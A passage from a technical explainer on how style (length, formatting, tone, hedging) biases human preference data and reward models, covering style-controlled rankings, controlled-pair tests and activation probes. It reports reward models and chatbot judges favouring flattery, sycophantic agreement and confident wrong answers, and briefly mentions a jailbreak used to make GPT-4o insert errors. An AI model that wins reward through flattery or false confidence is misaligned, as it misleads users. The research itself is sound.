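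Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $f_k$ is a count such as the number of tokens or headings, and $\gamma$ contains the style weights. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, and the two *Frankenstein* answers, measured in words, by 0.93. A final normalisation puts the features on a comparable scale.

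| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length wins 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots. The second row shows that the weight on lists is more than three times as large when the regression omits length. Answers with lists also tend to be long, so a regression that measures only formatting attributes some of the effect of length to lists.

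Removing the estimated effect of style left the top model in first place but changed the ranking below it. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

This regression improves on Sharma's by accounting for each chatbot's average strength, so a good chatbot that happens to be wordy does not push up the weight on length. But that strength is an average over all of a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot gives a longer and better answer when it works through a problem step by step, the regression attributes the improvement to length. LMSYS mention this case and call their analysis observational.

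In April 2025 the site extended the method to emoji and tone, using a language model to sort each chatbot's replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a very positive tone beat a neutral one 64% of the time and a negative one 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. After controlling for tone, emoji and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. The team accept that a cheerful tone may go with a willing and complete answer.

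Style control has since become routine. The site, now called Arena, still maintains a style-controlled text ranking. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the published dataset, a staff member updated it by hand. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another ranking with its own style control. Developers can try the regression on real votes with the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

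### Finding features nobody named

A regression on named features can only test the features its designers thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead derives features from the data in three steps.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result records how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers. The next step is therefore to train a sparse autoencoder for each dataset. This network has to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. This limit tends to produce features that each correspond to one recognisable contrast, such as one answer using emoji and the other not.

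To name each feature, the team show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the two answers. They test the resulting description by having a smaller model use it to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the property. They drop the feature if these judgements do not correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

Only then do they look at the choices. For each feature $j$ they fit

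$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the value of the feature for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. From this they calculate how much the predicted win rate changes between pairs in which answer A has more of the feature and pairs in which B does, with length held fixed.

The first two steps need no labels, so before paying for any, a developer can see in which respects the answers never differ, and therefore what can't be learned from the annotators' choices. The answers in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested subjects, came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. In Community Alignment, where one model had to write four answers with diverse values, the answers differ more in what they recommend. The annotators' instructions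 were the same in both.

Some of the effects on the choices are large:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
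| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions where it could stay neutral | −8 points |

People in HH-RLHF and on Reddit reward a definite answer, while people discussing abortion or religion in PRISM penalize it. Reddit and LMArena users also favor informal language, but annotators in the other three datasets that the team compared do the opposite. A developer who pools these datasets trains on conflicting preferences, and the theory of hidden context suggests that the resulting score will be a compromise that depends on the mix of data. Annotators within a single dataset can disagree too. In Community Alignment, they strongly prefer bullet points to paragraphs overall, but the team estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

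With about four active features per pair, the method achieves on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. When annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choice in writing, one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, but four inactive features picked at random also matched in 33.3%. Even an accurate description of a feature can suggest the wrong reason for a preference. Answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points in Community Alignment, although three quarters of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or left. When the team read the pairs, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model might still apply the penalty to questions where sustainability is relevant.

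Most importantly for the mixing of accuracy and style, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, before the analysis, though they kept doubtful cases. The 19 points for formatting therefore come from questions that mostly had no right answer, and they cannot show that annotators prefer formatting to accuracy. The method would not easily detect a preference for accuracy even if the removed questions were included, because the embeddings cover the answers without the questions. What makes an answer right changes from one question to the next, so no single contrast shared across a dataset could represent accuracy.

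The style-controlled ranking implies a smaller effect than 19 points. By its weights, an answer that goes from one standard deviation behind on lists, headings and bold text to one ahead on all three gains less than 4 points. The two figures come from votes in different periods, and Movva and colleagues use one feature for all formatting, while the ranking counts the three types separately. But Movva and colleagues also don't adjust for which chatbot wrote each answer. If better chatbots used more formatting, some of the 19 points are due to other differences between the chatbots. They note that the features may not cause the choices, and that a model can learn a feature even when it doesn't.

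### Comparing quick judgements with careful ones

Testing whether style hides mistakes requires establishing what the mistakes are. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two such tests on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions.

In the first study, crowd workers examined 900 outputs from four language models and from human-written references. One group rated each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten types of error it contained, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The error-marking task paid 60 pence per pair, compared with 30 for the rating task. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the material in the request lowered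 it much less.

The first group may still care about facts, because raters can't mark down errors they haven't noticed, and nobody had asked them to look anything up. The workers who ticked errors also gave overall ratings, and these followed the errors more closely, which suggests that attention explains part of the result. A developer might therefore get choices that depend more on accuracy by asking annotators to check the facts before choosing.

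The experiment included a test of whether people can judge accuracy separately from other qualities. Some outputs were the same model's replies to a different request. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, and a correct recipe is still correct if the request was about mending a bicycle. Workers rightly marked these mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Their poor overall impression had affected their judgement of accuracy, so adding a question about accuracy to the form may not be enough to get a label that measures accuracy alone.

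The second experiment varied style by giving the models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. This produced 1,500 outputs, and the three researchers checked 300 of them for errors themselves. The next table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | The researchers |
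|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate for answers generated without a hidden instruction, about a tenth for assertive answers, and more than half for cautious ones. So they judged the assertive answers the most accurate, although these were the least accurate by the researchers' count. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

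The percentages in the researchers' column come from small samples. If the 300 checks were spread evenly over the five conditions, each condition had about 60, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The crowd's shortfall is 6 points larger for assertive answers than for ordinary ones, which is less than one standard error. The difference between assertive and cautious answers is 17 points, a little over two standard errors. Crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors the researchers found, and tone probably affects how many they miss. The researchers were also checking their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

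Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the overall rating, but this could be because good answers tend to sound assertive or because assertiveness makes answers seem better. Hosking and colleagues also collected ratings on a scale, while a reward model learns from pairwise choices, so their figures do not carry over directly.

Other evidence on human judges supports the same conclusion, although none of it repeats the design exactly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberately planted flaws, so the location of the errors was known. They report a concerning bias in how these judges rated answers with factual errors, which the title summarizes as style over substance. Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and had crowd workers, without internet access, choose between an answer that corrected the misconception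 and a persuasive one that endorsed it. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the false beliefs themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes; either the wrong answer persuaded them or they couldn't tell which answer was right.

A developer can run a small version of this check on their own data. It needs 200 comparisons in which a careful reader can establish that exactly one answer is correct. The correct answer should be the longer one in 100 of them and the shorter one in the other 100. Suppose annotators chose the correct answer 90% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second. The difference of 15 points has a standard error of about 5, so it is unlikely to be chance. In log-odds, the two rates are 2.2 and 1.1. Half their sum, 1.65, is the weight on being correct, and half their difference, 0.55,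 is the weight on being longer. The developer can therefore separate the two weights with 200 careful readings, which was not possible with 15,000 automatic labels. However, the 0.55 still includes anything else that comes with length, such as headings or extra detail.

### When length carries information

The best defence of annotators who favour long answers is that the extra detail can be useful. When it is, a regression that controls for length removes credit for part of what makes the answer good. A chatbot that wins votes by adding a useful example then loses places in a style-controlled ranking, just as one that pads its answers does.

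The data partly support this defence. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem, and then fell. If annotators simply liked long text, ratings would have kept rising. Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic answers consistently did better with word count held fixed, so annotators respond to content as well as length.

However, annotators can avoid rewarding padding only if they notice it. In Hosking's second experiment, crowd workers reported repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For answers in complex language, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. When padding is written confidently or elaborately, annotators who want information may therefore end up preferring longer answers.

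Adding a count of relevant facts to the regression would not eliminate the weight on length, even if annotators cared only about facts. Suppose the true number of relevant facts correlates at 0.9 with length, and the count has a reliability of 0.8, which would be good for an automatic count. Under the formula for noisy readings, length then receives 51% of the true weight on facts, and the count receives only 43%. Length would look like the stronger influence only because it is easier to measure. To separate the two, a developer needs pairs in which the same answer appears with and without padding, and recorded choices rarely include such pairs.

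## Testing a reward model with controlled pairs of answers

A reward model can score any text, including answers that no annotator compared. A developer can therefore write pairs that are missing from the preference data, such as the same answer with and without padding, or the same padded answer with the right name and with the wrong one. If two answers differ in only one property, any difference between their scores comes from that property. Writing these pairs takes more work than correlating scores with word counts, but the correlation can have the opposite sign to the actual effect of length.

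### Why a correlation between score and length proves little

A reward model's scores can correlate with length even if the model ignores length. Suppose a model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and a developer tests it on a set in which 80% of the long answers and 50% of the short ones are correct. Long answers average 1.6 points and short ones 1.0, although adding words to an answer would never change its score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with tone. If the negative answers in a test set happen to contain more typos, the difference in average score between positive and negative answers includes the effect of the typos. A larger test set does not remove this effect, because its negative answers would still contain more typos.

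Pooling answers to different questions adds another distortion. Training does not determine how scores for one question compare with scores for another, so answers to a request for an essay may score around 4 and answers to the *Frankenstein* question around 1. Essays are longer, so the pooled correlation between length and score is positive even if the model scores the shorter answer higher on every question. The within-prompt correlation, calculated among answers to the same question, removes this distortion but not the one from the previous paragraph, since the longer answers to a question may also be better.

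Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B from here on), which then led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. The model's scores for that benchmark's answers have a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. Yet when the team lengthened correct solutions to arithmetic problems, the model ranked them above a wrong solution 67.7% of the time, down from 75.2%. The two results come from different questions, so extra length may well raise the score elsewhere. But a developer who knew only the correlation might have added a length penalty, which would have made the model worse at arithmetic.

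### Four answers to one question

A basic controlled test uses four answers. The plain correct answer to the *Frankenstein* question is a single sentence naming Mary Shelley, and the plain wrong answer is the same sentence with Percy's name. The elaborate correct answer puts the sentence under a heading and adds 200 words that restate the question and praise the novel's fame. The elaborate wrong answer is the same text with Percy's name throughout. The padding has to suit both names, so it can't contain "she", and it should tell the reader nothing useful, so it can't give the date of publication.

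The next table shows what five imaginary reward models might return.

| What the reward model does | Correct, plain | Correct, elaborate | Wrong, plain | Wrong, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores elaboration | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewards elaboration slightly | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Rewards elaboration heavily | 3.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Penalises elaboration heavily | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
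| Misses errors in elaborate text | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Comparing plain and elaborate answers of equal accuracy shows how much elaboration changes the score, and comparing correct and wrong answers in the same style shows how much accuracy changes it. The right name is worth 2.0 points. A slight reward for elaboration adds only 0.5, so a wrong answer never outscores a correct one. A heavy reward adds 2.5, so the elaborate wrong answer beats the plain correct one by 0.5. With a heavy penalty for elaboration, the plain wrong answer beats the elaborate correct one.

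The model that misses errors in elaborate text also scores the elaborate wrong answer above the plain correct one, but it does so because an error barely lowers its score when the answer is elaborate. Deducting 2.5 points from every elaborate answer would completely fix the model that heavily rewards elaboration. The same deduction would still leave this model's scores for the two elaborate answers only 0.1 points apart. A developer who compared only the plain correct answer with the elaborate wrong one could not distinguish these two faults.

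The elaborate answers differ from the plain ones in both length and layout, so separating those effects requires another version with the extra words but no heading. The test also needs many questions. With 400, the standard error on the share of pairs ranked correctly is at most 2.5 percentage points. These shares are easier to compare between reward models than differences in score, because a difference of half a point may be large for one model and trivial for another.

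*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example with three of the four answers. A reward model with eight billion parameters gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version then raised it by 0.19, to 4.66. This is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem.

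### Rewriting an answer twice

Few developers will write padding by hand for 400 questions, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite existing answers. But these rewrites also change things that should stay the same. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, no matter what they had told it to change.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for elaboration and 0.5 for clean spelling, and the original answer is plain and full of typos. Rewriting it to be elaborate also fixes the typos, so the rewrite scores 0.7 points more than the original, and the effect of elaboration looks more than three times as large as it is. If the original is instead elaborate and full of typos, it scores 0.3 points less than its plain, correctly spelled rewrite, and elaboration seems to lower the score.

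RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with this by rewriting the rewrite back to the original style and comparing the two rewritten texts. For a plain original $y$ to a question $x$, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ is the elaborate rewrite of $y$, and the second argument 0 asks for a plain version. For an elaborate original, it is

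$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

Both texts in each comparison now have clean spelling, so both formulas give 0.2 in the example. Averaging $\delta$ over the plain originals gives the effect of adding elaboration, and averaging it over the elaborate originals gives the effect of keeping it rather than removing it. Reber and colleagues warn that these two effects can differ substantially, so a developer should decide which one matters.

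The estimates are provably unbiased under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the property under test, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of that property. The first assumption is harder to satisfy for length, because a model may invent facts when it lengthens an answer and drop facts when it shortens one, and a further rewrite won't necessarily restore the dropped facts.

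An easy way to check for unwanted changes is to compare the score of the original answer with its score after both rewrites. The two scores should be about the same, because the answer has returned to its starting style. When the team tried this with positive and negative tone on answers from HH-RLHF, the distribution of scores shifted visibly, so the rewriter had changed something besides tone. They report that comparing averages and comparing originals with single rewrites were both highly sensitive to spurious associations in the data. For some properties, developers can avoid unwanted changes by using templates. To test hedging, for instance, a developer can put the same phrase in front of every answer and leave the rest untouched.

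### Correct answers against longer or better-formatted wrong ones

RM-Bench extends the four-answer design to three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and wrong answers, so a reward model could not succeed just by recognising the prose of a stronger chatbot. On general-knowledge questions, the team used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people then checked both answers. Each question yields nine comparisons. The two answers have the same style in three, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in three.

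In 2024 the team tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward, one of the best at the time, ranked 70.1% of all pairs correctly but only 46.6% of those in which the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. These figures imply an average of about 82% on the other pairs. The model could therefore often identify the better answer, but it ranked many pairs differently when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Nemotron-340B-Reward did no better overall despite its 340 billion parameters, ranking 69.5% of all pairs correctly.

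The benchmark can show that a reward model scores some wrong answers above correct ones, but it is less suited to measuring how much padding raises a score. Its short answers are summaries of the detailed ones, so they contain less information as well as fewer words. In the general-knowledge part, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so the wrong answers have a length advantage even when the styles match. About a third of the questions concern safety, where the "correct" answer may be a refusal and the "wrong" one may be entirely accurate. The scores are also two years old, and developers have since worked hard to reduce the effect of length.

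Fein and colleagues had a small language model attempt school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. If length does not affect a reward model's ranking, the reward model should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

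| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, performs at chance when the solutions have similar lengths, so it evidently can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems. Its score of 83.7% comes from rewarding length, and a test set whose correct solutions happened to be long would have made it look competent. The four newer models can tell the difference, but they are less accurate when the correct solution is long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers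 curated to remove the preference for long answers. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the drop in accuracy removes most of its margin over chance.

When two solutions to a school problem are both correct, it is reasonable to prefer one of 171 words to one of 477. The fault is that a short wrong solution can beat a correct one that has been lengthened. The experiment lacks a long wrong solution, the fourth answer in the grid. The newer models may score long solutions lower for their length, in which case a long wrong solution would lose points too. Or they may be worse at recognising correct reasoning in a long text, which would generally narrow the gap between right and wrong among long solutions. The small model that expanded the solutions may also have introduced mistakes, which would deserve a lower score. Adding a long wrong solution and rewriting the long correct one back to its original length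 would help to separate these explanations.

### Hedging and agreeing with the user

Fein's team tested hedging with multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They used correct and wrong answers, both with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. They argue that a good reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one.

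Hedging a correct answer lowered its win rate against a direct wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The reduction ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low, to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. In 15 of the 20 combinations of five reward models and four datasets, the direct wrong answer won more often than the hedged correct one. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer higher on only 26.5% of arithmetic questions.

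The models also mostly scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged ones higher 62.6% of the time on one dataset of factual questions. The penalty for hedging depended little on whether a model could answer the question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

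Some of this preference for certainty may come from human annotators. The analysis of HH-RLHF showed that its annotators penalised answers that expressed uncertainty, and a reader with a simple question has good reason to prefer a plain answer. But a chatbot trained on these scores will be rewarded for sounding certain even when it is guessing.

The team tested sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to each question. They used only questions for which the reward model ranked the correct answer first when there was no suggestion, so that favoring a wrong suggestion could not count as reasonable deference to the user.

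| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The second column, which shows results after a correct suggestion, serves as a control. Without a suggestion, each model had ranked the correct answer first on all these questions. A correct suggestion should only have helped, but DeBERTa then ranked the correct answer first on just 60% of them. Much of its apparent sycophancy may therefore be instability, meaning that any change to the prompt disturbs its ranking. Instability explains little of the sycophancy in Skywork-Qwen-8B, which failed to rank the correct answer first on only 4% of the questions after a correct suggestion but agreed with a wrong one on 24%. AllenAI-Llama-8B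 agrees with the user more than the other newer models do, whether the user is right or wrong.

A reward model's results can depend on things unrelated to the quality of an answer. When the question listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's results on arithmetic differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the difference was zero. A controlled test therefore also needs to vary the order of any options.

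Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models score answers higher when they are written in the style of particular chatbots. For 4,800 answers, they measured how probable each one was under a given language model compared with nine others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward scores. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, so relative probability accounts for about 1% of the variation in how scores rank the answers. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. These correlations don't come from controlled pairs, so a reward model that ignores style would show the same pattern if answers typical of a particular chatbot were also better.

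### Comparing reward models with people

Controlled pairs show what a reward model responds to, but not whether people respond in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested both reward models and people on the same pairs. The study covered length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. It used the RATE procedure to produce one version of each answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The four reward models had all been trained on the same public collection of comparisons, version 0.2 of the Skywork data.

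The team measured how often a reward model scored the altered answer higher, which they call *skew*, and how often its preference differed from the human majority's, which they call *miscalibration*. The models scored the formatted answer higher 89.5% of the time and the longer one higher 60.1% of the time. Miscalibration was 39.4% across all pairs. It was lowest for formatting, at roughly 15%, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, it was over 50%.

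Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on about 41% of the pairs. Similar rates don't imply agreement, since two judges who each choose the flattering answer at random half the time will disagree on about half the pairs. A developer who compares only the overall rates may therefore conclude that the model matches people when it chose flattery on different pairs than they did.

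The study also tested the commercial chatbots Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Developers who use chatbots to label comparisons could therefore introduce a preference for flattery into the training data, even when human annotators would have been fairly neutral.

To trace these differences to the training data, the team examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so on average the models favoured features that people mildly disliked. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as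 nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs.

The team suggest that training amplifies small imbalances in the data. Jargon fits this explanation, since it has only a slight advantage in the data but the models strongly prefer it. However, the size of an imbalance does not predict how far the models will depart from people. Lists had a much larger advantage than jargon but caused the least disagreement between models and people. Jargon in real comparisons may also accompany expert knowledge. If so, annotators had a good reason to choose answers with jargon, and the models learned to reward jargon even without the knowledge. As a remedy, the team also changed the data and retrained the models, which is a stronger test of the link between data imbalances and model preferences.

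This study uses human judgments as its standard, though the earlier evidence on missed errors shows that they are imperfect. A reward model with low miscalibration predicts those judgments well, including where people reward confident mistakes. Fein's tests instead compare the score with a known correct answer. A developer who wants accurate answers needs both comparisons, because agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy where people can't judge it.

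### What kinds of error a reward model can detect

A reward model could rank correct answers higher without checking whether they answer the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by altering the models' input. Their models score solutions to mathematics problems and were trained on labels of right and wrong, not human preferences, so the results apply only indirectly to preference models.

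In one experiment, a small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem and a reward model chose one. With no selection, the language model solved 24.8% of the problems on average across four test sets. Selection by the reward model raised this to 35.2%. When the researchers deleted the question and showed the reward model only the solutions, the average was still 32.2%, which preserved about 70% of the original gain. When they paired the solutions with the wrong questions, the average fell to 24.0%, slightly below the result with no selection.

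The researchers conclude that such models reward coherent reasoning more than an understanding of the problem. The first result supports this conclusion, since a solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to follow the steps without the question. But the mismatched questions changed the scores a lot, and changing the numbers in a question changed them even more, particularly on GSM8K. The models do compare the solution with the question when they have one. They seem to detect inconsistency, either within the solution or between it and the question.

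Consistency is a good sign that arithmetic is correct, because an error usually contradicts another line. It doesn't help with the *Frankenstein* question, because a sentence that names Percy Shelley as the author is as coherent as one that names Mary.

The summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues is the best evidence against the view that reward models respond mainly to surface features. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, the larger of the team's two reward models (6.7 billion parameters) scored the edited version higher almost as often as other people preferred it. The smaller one (1.3 billion) did so slightly less often, 79.4% of the time. The edits were general improvements, though some corrected facts. In one published example, an annotator changed a summary that said the writer no longer liked a girl to say that he still did, and the score rose by 0.64 points.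 In another, an annotator corrected a summary to say that the writer had lost a phone, not a good friend, and the score fell by the same amount.

The larger model's results also look better because, judging by a breakdown in the paper's appendix, about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer. On those edits, the model matched people, at 89.2% against 88.6%, but it fell well behind them when an edit made the summary shorter. If the two kinds of edit had been equally common, the model would have averaged 77.6% and people 82.4% by the breakdown's figures, a gap of almost 5 points instead of 2.

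Some of the team's other tests come closer to pure controlled pairs. Swapping the roles of the people in a summary changes the facts but hardly changes the length. The larger model almost always scored the original higher, and the smaller one did so 92.9% of the time. To test padding, the team compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher in 84.6% of cases, but the larger model did so in only 58.4%. The team also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts whose writers were not asking for advice. The smaller model scored the shorter, correct version higher only 34.3% of the time, and the larger one 74.5%. The larger model therefore penalized swapped roles and an irrelevant question more reliably than the smaller one, but penalized plain repetition less reliably.

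These reward models could recognise factual errors very reliably, even though they were small and are now six years old. But their input included the original post, so they could detect a swapped role by comparing two texts. A test of factual knowledge therefore needs wrong answers that contradict nothing in the question or in the rest of the answer, such as one where the only change to a sentence is replacing Mary's name with Percy's.

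## Looking inside the reward model: probes and learned features

Controlled pairs show how much a score changes when an answer gets longer or less accurate, but not how the network produces the change. Length might contribute to the score separately, so that a developer could remove its effect and leave the rest intact. Or the network might use one internal signal for both length and correctness, so that removing one damages the other. Two reward models that differ in this way could give identical results on the four-answer test. To tell them apart, researchers examine and alter the *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way from text to score.

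A reward model's activations contain information about almost everything in the text, including much that never affects the score. A probe that predicts an answer's length from the activations therefore shows only that they encode length. To show that the score depends on that information, a researcher has to remove or alter it in the activations and check that the score changes.

### Finding a direction and removing it

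Fein and colleagues worked with the activations of the last layer at the last token, from which the output layer computes the score. To find how these represent length, they took correct solutions to school arithmetic problems in a verbose and a concise version. They averaged the activations of each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}$$

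This is a linear probe, a direction in the activations that separates examples with a property from examples without it. For any new answer with activations $h$, the product $p^\top h$ gives its position along the direction. Null-space projection then subtracts that component:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component, and $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half of it. To remove several directions, the team first made them perpendicular to one another, which avoided subtracting their overlap twice.

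If the output layer is linear, with weights $w$, we can work out what this does to the score. Leaving aside any constant, the score is $r = w^\top h$, and after the projection it becomes

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

The score gains $w^\top p$ points for each unit along the direction. If $w^\top p$ is zero, the projection does not change the score, even if the probe measures length accurately.

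Suppose a reward model has only two activations, and their values for long answers exceed those for short ones by (3, 4) on average. That difference has length 5, so $p$ = (0.6, 0.8). If the output weights are (1, 0.5), each unit along $p$ adds 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 point to the reward.

| Answer | Activations | Score before | Position along $p$ | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
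| Correct, long | (5, 5) | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, short | (0, 2.5) | 1.25 | 2 | −0.75 |
| Wrong, long | (3, 6.5) | 6.25 | 7 | −0.75 |

Before the projection, the long wrong answer scores 3.75 points higher than the short correct one. Afterwards, length no longer affects the score, and a correct answer scores 1.25 points higher than a wrong one, the same gap as before between answers of equal length.

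If the same network has output weights (0.8, −0.6) instead, both correct answers score 1.0 and both wrong ones score −1.5. A probe could still read length perfectly from the activations, but length does not affect the score.

The projection worked so well in the table because the correct and wrong answers differed only in a direction perpendicular to $p$. Suppose instead that the wrong answers had activations (1, 1) and (4, 5), one unit to the left of the correct ones. With the original weights, a correct answer would score 1.0 point higher than its wrong counterpart before the projection but only 0.4 higher after it, so removing length would reduce the model's sensitivity to the error by 60%.

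### Removing length and hedging

The clearest result is for DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between its scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 after the projection, so most of its dependence on length lies along one direction. The probe was built only from arithmetic solutions, but it also worked on this benchmark, which includes many other kinds of request. In arithmetic, the share of lengthened correct solutions that the model ranked above wrong ones dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as for short solutions. This confirmed that the model relied on little besides length when scoring arithmetic.

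The four newer models had scored long correct solutions too low, and here the projection worked in the opposite direction.

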